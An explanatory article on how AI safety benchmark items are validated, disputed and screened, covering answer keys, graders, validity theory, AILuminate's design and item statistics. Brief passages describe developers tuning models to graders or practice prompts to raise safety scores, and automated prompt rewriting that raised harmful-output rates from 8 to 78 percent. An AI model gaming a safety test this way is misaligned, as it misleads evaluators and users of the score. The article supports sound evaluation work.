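# Validating, challenging and revising contested benchmark items in AI safety evaluation

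## What a benchmark item is and how it comes to be contested

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a scoring rule, that researchers run on AI models to compare them or to find out whether a model has some property. Safety benchmarks test for properties that bear on harm, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests or could break into a computer network. The result is usually one number, the share of tasks the model passed. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that these numbers now shape pre-release evaluations, procurement guidelines and the documents in which companies describe their models, although people rarely audit what the numbers measure.

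An item is one scored unit of a benchmark: a question, a prompt, or an agent task in which the model uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. A benchmark can hold thousands of items, and some of them are wrong. The Stanford AI Lab cites GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems in which reviewers found 88 flawed questions. The same model, DeepSeek-R1, ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark was revised and in second place afterwards.

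A flawed item is one that someone has shown to have a wrong answer, an ambiguous or unanswerable task, or faulty scoring. A contested item is one that somebody disputes, and it may not prove flawed, because people sometimes dispute items for bad reasons. Some disputes are also about what the test should measure, and correcting errors in the item can't settle those.

### One item taken apart

An invented item from a test of refusal shows the four parts of a benchmark item. The prompt is "My neighbour's shed has a four-digit padlock. Tell me step by step how to open it without the code." The answer key, which records the outcome that counts as correct or safe, is "refuse". The grader, which decides whether a reply earns the point, is a short program that searches the reply for phrases such as "I can't" and "I won't". People and AI models can also grade replies. HELM Safety, a suite of five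 safety benchmarks that Stewart and colleagues examined, averages the marks of two AI models. The last part is the claim that the score supports, in this case that a model that passes this item and a hundred like it tends to refuse requests for help with crime.

The key may be wrong. Suppose the benchmark also contains harmless requests, to catch models that refuse everything, and the padlock item has the key that belongs to the harmless request next to it in the file. Every model that refuses the padlock request then loses the point. Or suppose an editor changed "my neighbour's shed" to "my shed" but left the key alone, so that ordinary help with one's own padlock counts as unsafe. Real errors can be just as mundane. In ThaiExam, a benchmark built from Thai school and investment examinations, the Stanford AI Lab found that text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven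 as the one for three, which changed the meaning of questions and invalidated their keys.

Ambiguous wording is harder to spot. The padlock prompt doesn't say whether the neighbour has agreed. Someone who is feeding the neighbour's rabbits for a week and has lost the code would write the same two sentences. Asking whether the neighbour has agreed is arguably the best response available, but the answer key gives no way to score it. Some reasoning questions in ThaiExam have a similar problem because they call for judgements that depend on cultural norms and so have no single correct answer.

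An item can also set an impossible task, such as when the prompt refers to "the padlock in the attached photo" but the photo is missing. A sensible model points out that it sees no photo. The program fails that reply because it contains no refusal phrase, while a more lenient grader that passes any reply without instructions would pass every model. Neither result measures the model's willingness to help a burglar. Agent tasks are more prone to this failure because they need files, servers and software to all be in place when the test runs.

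The grader can also be wrong. The program misses a refusal worded "That isn't something I'm willing to help with", and it counts as a refusal a response that opens with "I can't condone burglary" but then explains the trick with the shackle. The Stanford AI Lab describes a mathematics grader that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00". When its researchers inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K as scored on the HELM leaderboard, they judged about 30 invalid. Grading problems accounted for 93 percent of those, and wrong keys and ambiguous questions accounted for the rest. The researchers chose GSM8K because its grading problems were severe, so the proportion can't be generalized to other benchmarks. It does show that checking only the questions and keys can miss most of the errors.

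Finally, an item may work exactly as its writer intended and still be irrelevant to what the test is for. If the padlock request is translated into Welsh, a model with poor Welsh may decline because it cannot understand the question, and the grader records a refusal. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) gives the classic example, a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that poor readers get scores that are too low. In a refusal test, poor comprehension can instead make a model's safety score too high.

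Other disputes about relevance are harder to settle. For decades, hobbyists have explained how to open cheap padlocks, so a critic could say that a model's refusal to repeat the explanation prevents no harm and should not count toward a safety score. The test developer could answer that the item measures how the model responds to a stated bad purpose. Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue". In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as their aim. Whether the padlock item belongs likewise depends on what the test developer set out to measure.

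### From a pass to a claim

In psychology, a construct is the attribute that a test is meant to measure, which here is the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of that attribute. Stewart and colleagues divide this interpretation into data, claim and warrant. The data are the passes and failures on individual items. The claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant is the justification for inferring the claim from the data, in this case the assumption that a single tendency to refuse caused the passes and failures.

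The flaws in the padlock item affect different points on this chain. A wrong key or a faulty grader makes the data wrong, and correcting it may require no theory. Bad Welsh undermines the warrant, because the model did decline, as recorded, but for a reason unrelated to refusing harm. Rerunning the test exposes neither problem. A wrong key produces the same wrong mark every time, which is why *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, treats reliability (getting the same score twice) as necessary but insufficient.

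Three accounts of validity dominate the discussion, and they give different advice about a disputed item.

Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. Validity therefore belongs to the meaning of the scores, not to the test. He named two threats to it. Construct-irrelevant variance is differences in score that come from something other than the construct, as with the Welsh prompt. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out important parts of the construct. A hundred single-message padlock prompts would underrepresent refusal because they leave out long conversations in which the user comes back with excuses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68 percent of the safety benchmarks it surveyed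 rely on isolated single-turn exchanges.

Messick also counts the consequences of testing as evidence about validity, but he treats a bad outcome for the person tested as a measurement problem only if it comes from a defect in the test. A bad outcome that comes from an accurate result is a matter of social policy. So a company whose model fails a safety test has grounds to contest an item only if the failure comes from a defect in the test.

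In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Michael Kane proposes writing out the interpretation of a score as an argument, with every inference and assumption stated, and then checking whether the argument is complete and its steps plausible. More ambitious claims need more support. The claim "This model refuses blunt requests for help with petty burglary, in English, in one message" needs fairly little support beyond sound items, while "This model is safe" needs a great deal, and the padlock item provides almost none of it.

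Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think all this has strayed from the point. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Validity is then a question of fact about the test and the world. If a model has no general tendency to refuse, only separate habits about burglary, poisons and copyright, then a refusal score does not measure a single attribute, and correcting items will not change that. Stewart and colleagues adopted this definition for their audit of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and concluded that its single score mixes several attributes.

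A misprinted answer key is a defect on any of these accounts, but they differ when the complaint is about relevance. Borsboom's definition is the most demanding, and a test developer may be unable to meet it for years. Kane's is probably the most useful in a dispute, because the critic must name the inference that fails and the test developer can respond by making a smaller claim. The professional standards for human testing follow Messick and Kane in treating validity as a property of the interpretations and uses of test scores.

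Each of the three requires a written definition of the construct, and many benchmarks lack an adequate one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which more than half used a contested definition or none, and a little under half reported no validation. *EvalSafetyGap* adds from the same review that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewed articles date from 2018 to 2024, so newer benchmarks may do better. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 38 percent of safety benchmarks explicitly ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. In the rest, neither a critic who argues that the padlock item is irrelevant nor someone defending it has an outside document to appeal to.

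Researchers can also study the problem through benchmark results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines whether scores on 56 capability and safety benchmarks agree across tests that supposedly measure the same thing (convergent validity) and diverge across tests of different things (discriminant validity). This can show that a benchmark as a whole is measuring something unexpected, but finding the items responsible takes further work.

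### Errors in both directions

A faulty item can make a model look either less safe or safer than it is. With the padlock item, an error in the answer key made safe models look unsafe, and a crude grader passed an unsafe model because its response began with a disclaimer.

Broken items in a test of dangerous capability can make a model look less dangerous than it is. In a hypothetical test, each of fifty tasks requires a model to break into a practice server and retrieve a hidden file. The company requires extra security before it releases any model that completes at least 75 percent of the tasks. That threshold is a cut score, the score at which the decision changes. On five of the tasks the server never starts, so no model or human could succeed. A model completes 36 tasks, so its reported score is 72 percent and the company releases it without the extra security. However, it completed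 80 percent of the 45 working tasks, which is above the cut score. No one could detect this from the total score alone.

An item can also easily make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the task description contains the password, or a published solution was in the training data, the model retrieves the file without breaking into anything. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant easiness, and lists stray clues and over-familiar material among its causes.

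The errors do not necessarily cancel. Broken servers push every model's score down, leaked passwords push scores up, and a given benchmark may have many of one and none of the other. The consequences also differ, since a wrongly high score may delay a harmless product, while a wrongly low score may lead to the release of a harmful one.

### The parties and the rules they work under

Three parties have a stake in an item: the test developer, the tested party and the users of the score. The test developer writes and maintains the benchmark. The tested party is the person who sits the test in a human examination, and the company whose model is scored in an AI evaluation. The users of the score act on it, and they include company staff deciding whether to release a model, regulators and purchasers. One company can fill all three roles if it writes a test, runs it on its own model and uses the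 result to decide whether to release that model.

A company has strong reason to dispute an item that wrongly makes its model look unsafe, but little reason to report one that wrongly makes it look safe, such as a task the model failed because a server never started. If the same broken task were in a benchmark of general programming skill, the company would have reason to report it, because a low score there is bad for sales. Disputes therefore cannot be the only way to find bad items in safety benchmarks.

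Outsiders could object to items instead, if they could see them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they usually can't, because evaluators routinely discard the records of test conditions, item content and individual responses after computing the total score. Its remedy is a shared archive, OpenEval, which so far holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

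Human testing has had written rules for these relationships for sixty years. The broadest are *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education have published together since 1966. The current edition dates from 2014, and a joint committee is revising it. AERA announced the committee's membership in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024).

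Professional certification, which examines people such as nurses, crane operators and financial planners, has two further sets of rules. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) accredits certification programmes. It was formed in 1977 in cooperation with the US government as a body for the health professions, and widened its scope to all professions in 1989, according to the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *NCCA Commissioners* page. The 2021 edition of its 23 standards has applied since the application deadline of January 31, 2023, according to the institute's *NCCA Standards and Revisions*.

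The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 17024, which sets requirements for bodies that certify people. Its third edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), replaced the 2012 edition in March 2026. It adds requirements on certifiers' use of AI and still provides for appeals. Certifiers have a 36-month transition period, and IAS (2026), an accreditation body, makes compliance with its transition policy a condition of keeping accreditation. None of these documents covers AI models as test-takers, and AI benchmark developers have no such accreditation to lose.

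A deeper obstacle to borrowing their rules is that the candidate in a professional examination answers the questions, lives with the result and brings the appeal, while in AI evaluation the model answers and its developer disputes the items. To argue properly that the answer key for the padlock item is wrong, the developer needs to see the prompt, the key and preferably the grader, and it can then train its next model on them. Even without training on the item itself, a developer that knows the grader searches for "I can't" can teach the model to say it more often, which will raise the score whether or not the model's conduct improves. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes that overlap between training data and test items arises both deliberately and by accident, and can stay hidden unless developers report it.

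Human candidates also share leaked questions, which has always worried examiners. But a nurse who successfully disputes a question usually won't take that examination again, whereas an AI company will submit another model within months. If a test developer answers the company's complaint in full, by showing it the item and explaining the answer key, the developer may have to replace the item even if it was sound.

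## Validating items before the test is used

Finding bad items before release takes much less work than defending them later, because a test developer who explains an item to defend it may have to replace it. Exam developers have a fairly settled routine for this. They define what the test should measure, plan what the items must cover, write the items, have experts answer and review them, try them out, measure how well people do on them, and then freeze the set.

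The safety benchmark AILuminate went through most of this routine. It tests whether general-purpose chatbots resist requests for dangerous, illegal or undesirable content. MLCommons, a nonprofit association with academics and companies on its board, developed it. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the association built version 1.0 and what it left out.

### Defining what counts as a failure

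The definition of the construct has to be precise enough that two people can apply it independently to the same response and agree. AILuminate defines its construct in a document called the assessment standard, which divides hazards into 12 categories, including violent crimes, privacy and defamation, and describes acceptable and unacceptable responses in each. Under nonviolent crimes, for example, a response may describe theft but may not enable, encourage or endorse it.

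The padlock request from the invented refusal test would belong in that category, and applying the standard to it suggests that its answer key may be wrong. Annotators, the people who label responses, judge the response and use the prompt only as context. They tend to mark truly ambiguous cases as benign. They let a chatbot repeat common knowledge unless the user shows malicious intent, but facts assembled into a plan of action no longer count as common knowledge. The person at the neighbour's shed has not clearly shown malice and the trick is widely known, so a reply that explains it might well pass, in which case the key "refuse" is wrong. But step-by-step instructions might count as a plan. Annotators could still disagree about that, but only over the meaning of one phrase in a document, which the test developer can clarify before commissioning a thousand prompts that depend on it.

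A written definition also lets people see when a category is narrower than its name. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, AILuminate's annotators check whether the response gives advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose and adds "please consult a doctor" therefore passes, and Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark doesn't test. A hospital that bought a chatbot because of that grade would be misreading it, and anyone could show this by pointing to the standard. Only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks surveyed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* explicitly state which risks they leave out.

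### Planning coverage

A blueprint is a plan of what the items must cover and in what proportions. *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, 2012) summarizes the usual procedure for examinations, in which designers divide the subject into facets, decide how difficult the items should be, write a pool of items for each facet and set each facet's share of the test. The blueprint is the best protection against missing topics, because a reviewer can find every item sound and still not notice that a topic such as poisons is absent.

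AILuminate's blueprint pairs each of the 12 hazards with two kinds of user. Naive users ask for harmful content directly. Knowledgeable users, who know a little about how chatbots screen requests, add a misleading context, such as a claim to be an AI safety researcher. The benchmark's practice and official sets each have 1,000 prompts per hazard, which the prompt writers had to split evenly between the two kinds of user.

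The AILuminate plan leaves out expert attackers, who adapt their wording to each refusal, and conversations longer than one prompt and one response. These are large omissions. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software to rewrite prompts repeatedly, and the prompts' success rate at eliciting harmful behaviour rose from 8 percent to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds. The plan's omissions are at least stated, and most safety benchmarks also stop at a single exchange.

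People can also dispute the choice to give every hazard the same number of prompts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* takes estimates of real demand from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, where sexual content accounts for about 6 percent of queries and self-harm for about 0.05 percent. Equal numbers make sense if each hazard gets its own grade, as in AILuminate, but the overall grade then doesn't measure how often ordinary users will meet unsafe responses. A blueprint weighted by demand, however, would hardly test self-harm at all.

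### Writing the items

MLCommons paid outside suppliers to write the prompts. It invited six of more than 25 interested organizations to submit full proposals, had six of its members score them, and chose three. Using several suppliers protects against all the items sharing one group's habits of phrasing, a flaw that is hard to see from inside one organization.

The contracts required new prompts, though suppliers could produce variants of a new prompt from a template. Suppliers had to hand over the templates and record, for every prompt, the type of user, the original language and whether a language model had written or translated any of it. Such records are very useful once somebody finds a fault, though they don't make an item sound. If a template contains an ambiguous phrase, the test developer can find every prompt that repeats it.

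Writing new items also reduces the chance that models have already seen them. AILuminate's developers report, in a questionnaire appended to Ghosh and colleagues' paper, that they avoided publicly available sources but did not search the web for copies of the prompts that suppliers delivered.

Many developers instead use items that are easy to obtain. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that 12 percent drew their items only from readily accessible datasets and another 27 percent did so in part. It gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. AIME questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers. A set of questions like this can be a bad sample even if every question is correct.

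### Expert answers and the content validity ratio

Expert review works best when the experts answer each item before they see the key, because an expert who reads the key first can easily persuade herself that it is right. If three specialists independently agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is probably wrong. If they give three different answers, the wording may be ambiguous or the question may have no settled answer. When the disagreement is about values, adding more experts may not resolve it.

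Published descriptions often don't make clear which of these happened. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting with human pathogens. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives several models' results on the test, subject-matter experts developed and validated all the questions. "Validated" could mean that several experts answered every question blind and the writers dropped those on which the experts disagreed, or that a colleague read the answer key and saw nothing wrong with it. Most AILuminate prompts have no fact to look up, so its experts and annotators agree on rules for judging responses. For a test of biological knowledge, experts have to agree on each answer, and anyone using the score needs to know how they reached that agreement.

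Experts can also judge whether an item belongs in the test. The best-known measure of this is the content validity ratio, which the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe published in 1975. He worked on tests for hiring and promotion, and he worried that American courts would settle what counted as adequate evidence for such tests if his profession didn't. In his method each member of a panel rates an item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If n of N experts choose "essential", then

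CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. Suppose ten specialists in burglary prevention rate the padlock item and eight call it essential. Half the panel is five, so the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6, which is the 80 percent vote on a different scale. Salisbury University's *Calculating CVR* recommends using such results to help decide which items to revise or remove.

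Whether 0.6 is high enough depends on how easily it could arise by chance. If all ten experts chose by coin toss, eight or more would choose "essential" about 5.5 percent of the time, just over the conventional limit of 5 percent. Lawshe's table of minimum values sets 0.62 for a panel of ten, so the padlock item fails, but one more vote would raise it to 0.8 and it would pass. The required value should rise steadily as panels get smaller, but Wilson and colleagues point out that the table gives 0.78 for nine experts and only 0.75 for eight. Lawshe's colleague Lowell Schipper calculated the values, and no record survives of how he did it. The gap between 0.60 and 0.62 is a poor reason to discard a good item.

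The ratio has more serious limits. It doesn't show whether the answer key is right. The padlock item could have "comply" as its correct answer and still score 0.6, because the panel voted only on whether the request belonged in the test. The experts may also have read the ambiguous prompt differently and voted for different versions of the item. The ratio doesn't distinguish a dissenter who finds the item useful from one who finds it pointless. It also doesn't identify missing facets, as the website Statistics By Jim notes, because a panel can only vote on the items it is given.

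The word "essential" also causes difficulty when people apply Lawshe's method to AI. Lawshe asked about knowledge that a job requires, and an electrician's test may well need a particular question about earthing. In a bank of 12,000 prompts, hardly any single prompt is essential, because a similar one could replace it. A sensible panel would rate each prompt "useful, but not essential", and a good benchmark would score −1 on every item. The ratio probably makes more sense for the rows of the blueprint, where ten experts could vote on whether a safety test must cover a topic such as burglary.

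AILuminate's prompts had a much lighter review than this. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, across four languages, and MLCommons analysed the whole collection for variety and coverage. The volunteers saw at most 750 prompts, while the English sets alone contain 24,000. A sample of that size can expose generally poor work from a supplier, but it misses most individually flawed prompts. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that development included no public comment period, which might have brought in objections from people outside the working group.

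### Trying the items out

In a pilot, the test developer runs the draft items on a few models and reads the responses. This is the easiest way to find an agent task whose server never starts, a prompt that refers to a missing photo, or a grader that rejects "$4.00". Expert reviewers easily miss such faults because the written question looks fine. Bean and colleagues recommend sorting the failures by cause and checking whether they come from something the test isn't meant to measure.

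For AILuminate's text prompts, the closest thing to a pilot was version 0.5, which MLCommons released for feedback. MLCommons's trial of a future test combining images with text is a clearer example. One item paired a picture of a bleach bottle with the question "Should I drink this?" Some openly available models seemed safe because they had misunderstood the request, which Ghosh and colleagues call being "safe by accident". This is the same problem as with the padlock request in Welsh. The developers found it in the trial by reading responses, while they could still change the items. They also tried automatic graders, but none accurately reproduced the human judgements.

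The grader needs separate validation because it decides every item. To build the grader for its AILuminate benchmark, MLCommons had two companies label responses from several AI systems. Three people judged whether each response violated the standard, and the majority vote was treated as the correct label. The developers then tuned several AI models and combined them into the grader. They chose the combination mainly to avoid passing unsafe responses, and accepted that it would fail many safe ones. They report that grader error is the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, large enough that a system's plausible scores can span more than one grade. They would like clearer instructions for annotators and more people judging each response.

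Adding more annotators would not help where lay annotators all miss the same thing. MLCommons asked a group from Stanford's medical school to label responses about suicide and self-harm because a psychiatrist may recognize an unacceptable reply that looks harmless to an average annotator. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reports the same problem in its own small benchmark on teenagers' mental health. The benchmark's AI grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77 percent of 30 sampled items, and most disagreements arose where the expert had inferred something that the text left unsaid. With so few items, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent.

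### Human baselines

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same items under comparable conditions. Its most practical use is to catch impossible tasks. In the hypothetical break-in test with five dead servers, a competent human tester would have solved most of the tasks but none of those five, so the developer would have found the fault in an afternoon. To catch such faults, the developer has to keep the results for each item, because an average of 80 percent could just as easily come from a test that is moderately hard throughout.

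A low expert baseline is harder to interpret. All the models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* beat the human experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, with scores from 48.3 to 61 percent, so the experts must have scored below 48.3 percent. Each expert answered their own subset of the questions, while the models answered the full set. The questions may be very hard even for specialists, or some may have wrong keys or vague wording. The experts' individual answers would help to separate these possibilities, because experts tend to agree on another answer when the key is wrong and to give scattered answers when the question is hard.

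The meaning of a human baseline is less obvious in a test of refusal, because it isn't useful to compare a model with how often a typical person would help with a burglary. Human raters can instead show how far people agree on which responses are acceptable. Apart from the top grade, AILuminate's grades depend on how a system compares with the two best performers among smaller, openly available models. This comparison shows which products are safer than others, but it can't expose a prompt that every model fails because the scoring rule is unreasonable, since the reference models fail it too.

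### Freezing the set

Before the test is used, the developer finalises the items, answer keys and grader, and labels them as a version. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether a score changed because the model improved or because the test changed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends recording the exact wording of scoring rubrics and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), and the exact version of any AI grader, because small changes in wording can alter safety judgements.

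AILuminate's suppliers produced more than twice as many prompts as the test needed. MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool, so neither set should be noticeably harder. Companies can obtain the practice prompts and use them to find weaknesses, but the official prompts are secret, and there are reserve prompts to rotate into the official set. If a model does much better on the practice prompts, its developer has probably tuned it to them.

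The random draw also partly addresses the complaint that outsiders can't inspect a secret test. If a critic finds that 3 percent of the practice prompts are ambiguous, then about 3 percent of the official prompts are likely to be ambiguous too, although the critic can't say which ones.

The official test is hard to keep secret, however, because MLCommons has to send the prompts to the system being tested, often on the servers of the company that made it. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail. Sources also differ on which prompts are public. Ghosh and colleagues describe the 1,200 openly released prompts as a tenth of the practice set, whereas MLCommons' *Technical Users* page describes the demonstration test, which has the same number of prompts, as a 10 percent sample of the official one. If the page is right, part of the secret test is on the internet, but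 the page may just be loosely worded.

### How much of this developers do

Few benchmarks get even this much checking. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78 percent define what they measure, though often in contested terms, and only 32 percent compare models with a human baseline. Hiring human testers costs more than writing a definition, which may explain much of the difference.

These figures are approximate. Pairs of reviewers coded 46 of the articles independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only work from leading conferences, so it misses tests that companies release without peer review. Only 8 percent of its benchmarks concern alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. The survey of 210 benchmarks is more relevant to safety testing, though it also describes its counts as indicative.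 Nearly all of those benchmarks (198) include some acknowledgement of uncertainty in their results, but typically in a disclaimer.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) gives benchmark developers 46 criteria, drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. Under these criteria, developers should define the concept they want to measure, explain how it becomes a task, involve domain experts, validate any automatic grader, and report how well people and random guessing do. After release, they should name a contact and give users a way to report problems. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks scored in the paper, developers had neither repeated their runs on the same model nor reported any statistical uncertainty.

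Reuel and colleagues describe the list as a minimum, and they leave out construct validity because judging it would take in-depth work by specialists in each field. The 14 criteria for the design stage also omit a more basic check, whether the answer keys are right. A developer could involve domain experts, as the list requires, without having them answer a single item.

Bean and colleagues apply their own checklist to GSM8K and conclude that it is "a generally valid benchmark" for grade-school mathematics. They note that human annotators tested the questions for reliability before release. But reviewers found 88 flawed questions that the annotators had missed, and found them only after the benchmark had been used to test models. Both findings can be true because the checklist mostly concerns a benchmark's design, and a well-designed benchmark can still contain dozens of bad items.

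## Finding suspect items in the pattern of results

Once many models have taken a test, the developer can search the results for bad items that earlier checks missed, because a bad item often produces an odd pattern of passes and failures.

The data form a response matrix, a table with one row for each model and one column for each item. A cell contains 1 if the model passed the item and 0 if it failed. Adding up a row gives the model's total score, while the search for suspect items uses the columns.

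### Difficulty and discrimination

An item's difficulty, written p, is the share of models that pass it, so a high p means an easy item. Some faults show up in p alone. In the hypothetical break-in test, the five tasks whose server never starts have a p of 0. But a working task that is too hard for every current model also has a p of 0, so someone has to try the task to find out whether it is broken.

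Discrimination is how well an item separates models that score high overall from those that score low. The simplest measure is the point-biserial correlation:

r = ((M1 − M0)/s)·√(pq)

Here M1 is the average total score of the models that passed the item, M0 is the average of those that failed it, s is the standard deviation of all the total scores, and q = 1 − p is the share that failed. The result lies between −1 and 1. A good item has a clearly positive value, because the models that pass it also tend to do well on the rest of the test.

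Suppose the padlock item is mistakenly keyed "comply". Half the models comply and pass, and they average 55 out of 100 on the whole test. The other half refuse and fail, and they average 75. If s is 15, then r = ((55 − 75)/15) × √(0.5 × 0.5) = −0.67. The safer models are failing the item, so the developer flags it for a person to check. With the right key, the same replies would give a correlation of about +0.67.

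Most cases are less clear. Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, report a rule of thumb that an item with a correlation below 0.3 is not a good item, and that testers may review it for ambiguous wording or a wrong key. The limit is loose because items correlate more strongly in a test of one narrow subject than in a broad one. The formula also gives no result for the tasks with dead servers, because no model passed them and there is therefore no M1.

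### The two-parameter model

Both p and r depend on which models took the test. If only the latest models take it, p rises for nearly every item although the items haven't changed. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the ability of each model and the properties of each item together. In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

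where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. "Ability" is the conventional word even when, as in a refusal test, it means a tendency to refuse. A model whose θ equals b has an even chance of passing. If b is 0 and a is 1.5, a model with a θ of 1 passes 82 percent of the time and a model with a θ of −1 passes 18 percent of the time. If a is only 0.2, those figures are 55 and 45 percent, and the item reveals very little about either model. The padlock item with the wrong key would have a negative a.

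The simpler Rasch model, or one-parameter model, gives every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of passing, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

All these versions assume that, once θ is known, passing one item has no bearing on passing another. Prompts written from a single template may break this assumption, because a model that misreads a phrase in the template is likely to misread it in every prompt that contains it.

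### Screening benchmarks for bad items

The GSM8K figures that the Stanford AI Lab cites come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the common practice of reporting an average score. Treating the average as a full summary of a model's performance assumes that it doesn't matter which items the model passed. Truong and colleagues show that this assumption, together with the independence of items, leads to the Rasch model, in which greater ability raises the chance of passing every item. Two items should therefore never be negatively correlated, and each item should correlate positively with the total score.

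They use three statistics to look for items that break this rule. The first is the correlation between the item and the total score. The second is the item's average tetrachoric correlation with the other items. Tetrachoric correlation treats each pass or failure as the sign of a hidden continuous quantity, with a pass whenever the quantity exceeds some threshold, and estimates how strongly two items' hidden quantities are correlated. The third is the scalability coefficient, which adds up an item's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce.

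Truong and colleagues first tried the statistics on 997 GSM8K questions, including the 88 that earlier reviewers had marked as flawed. All three statistics found flawed questions faster than two simpler measures, one of which was the amount of disagreement among models. But their accuracy dropped quickly further down the list, and each missed flawed questions that another caught. Flawed questions that go undetected can distort model rankings, as when DeepSeek-R1 jumped in rank after GSM8K was revised.

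The researchers then applied the tetrachoric statistic to nine benchmarks. These were GSM8K, four medical or mathematical sets (MedQA and three parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects), five other MMLU subjects treated as one set, the common-sense test OpenBookQA, ThaiExam, and the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. Reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each. The highest share found to have real flaws in any benchmark was 84 percent, or 42 out of 50.

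That is the highest figure of the nine, but how useful it is depends on how many questions were flawed. If the whole set has the same share of invalid questions as the GSM8K sample from HELM, roughly 30 percent, a reviewer who picked 50 at random would find about 15. Even so, the method found 16 flawed GSM8K questions that the earlier revision had missed.

One AIR-Bench example shows a flaw in a safety item that these statistics detect. The prompt uses heavy slang to ask for a graphic novel character, a scheming South Asian "bird" (woman) who runs a technology company. The item tests whether the model will write a negative stereotype. Models that didn't know the slang wrote about actual birds and scored better than models that understood the request.

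*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compares the existing statistics with a new one, the signed isotonic R². For any two items, it measures how much of the variation in results on the first can be explained by results on the second, using a rule that never predicts worse results on the first from better results on the second. The value is negative if results on the two items move in opposite directions. An item's average value across all the other items determines its place in the queue for review. The method also works for items with partial credit.

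The table gives the chance that each statistic ranks a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Statistic | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Ordinary correlation with other items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Tetrachoric correlation with other items | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
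| Correlation with the rest of the test | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Discrimination (a) in the two-parameter model | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |

The new statistic clearly outperforms tetrachoric correlation only in high-school mathematics, and even there ordinary correlation does nearly as well. This may be because, on pass-or-fail items, the new statistic is similar to a squared correlation that keeps its sign. Its practical advantage over tetrachoric correlation is speed. For GSM8K, Hardy and colleagues computed it and a batch of other statistics in 22 seconds, while tetrachoric correlation alone took 190 seconds.

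All these figures are probably too high. Hardy and colleagues took their lists of bad items from Truong and colleagues and from the earlier revision. Truong's reviewers had concentrated on questions with suspicious correlations, so a bad question with ordinary-looking results may count as a good one in the comparison.

### Why a flag is not proof

A low value is not enough to tell whether the key, the wording or the grader is at fault, as Hardy and colleagues acknowledge, and sometimes nothing is at fault. A person still has to review the item.

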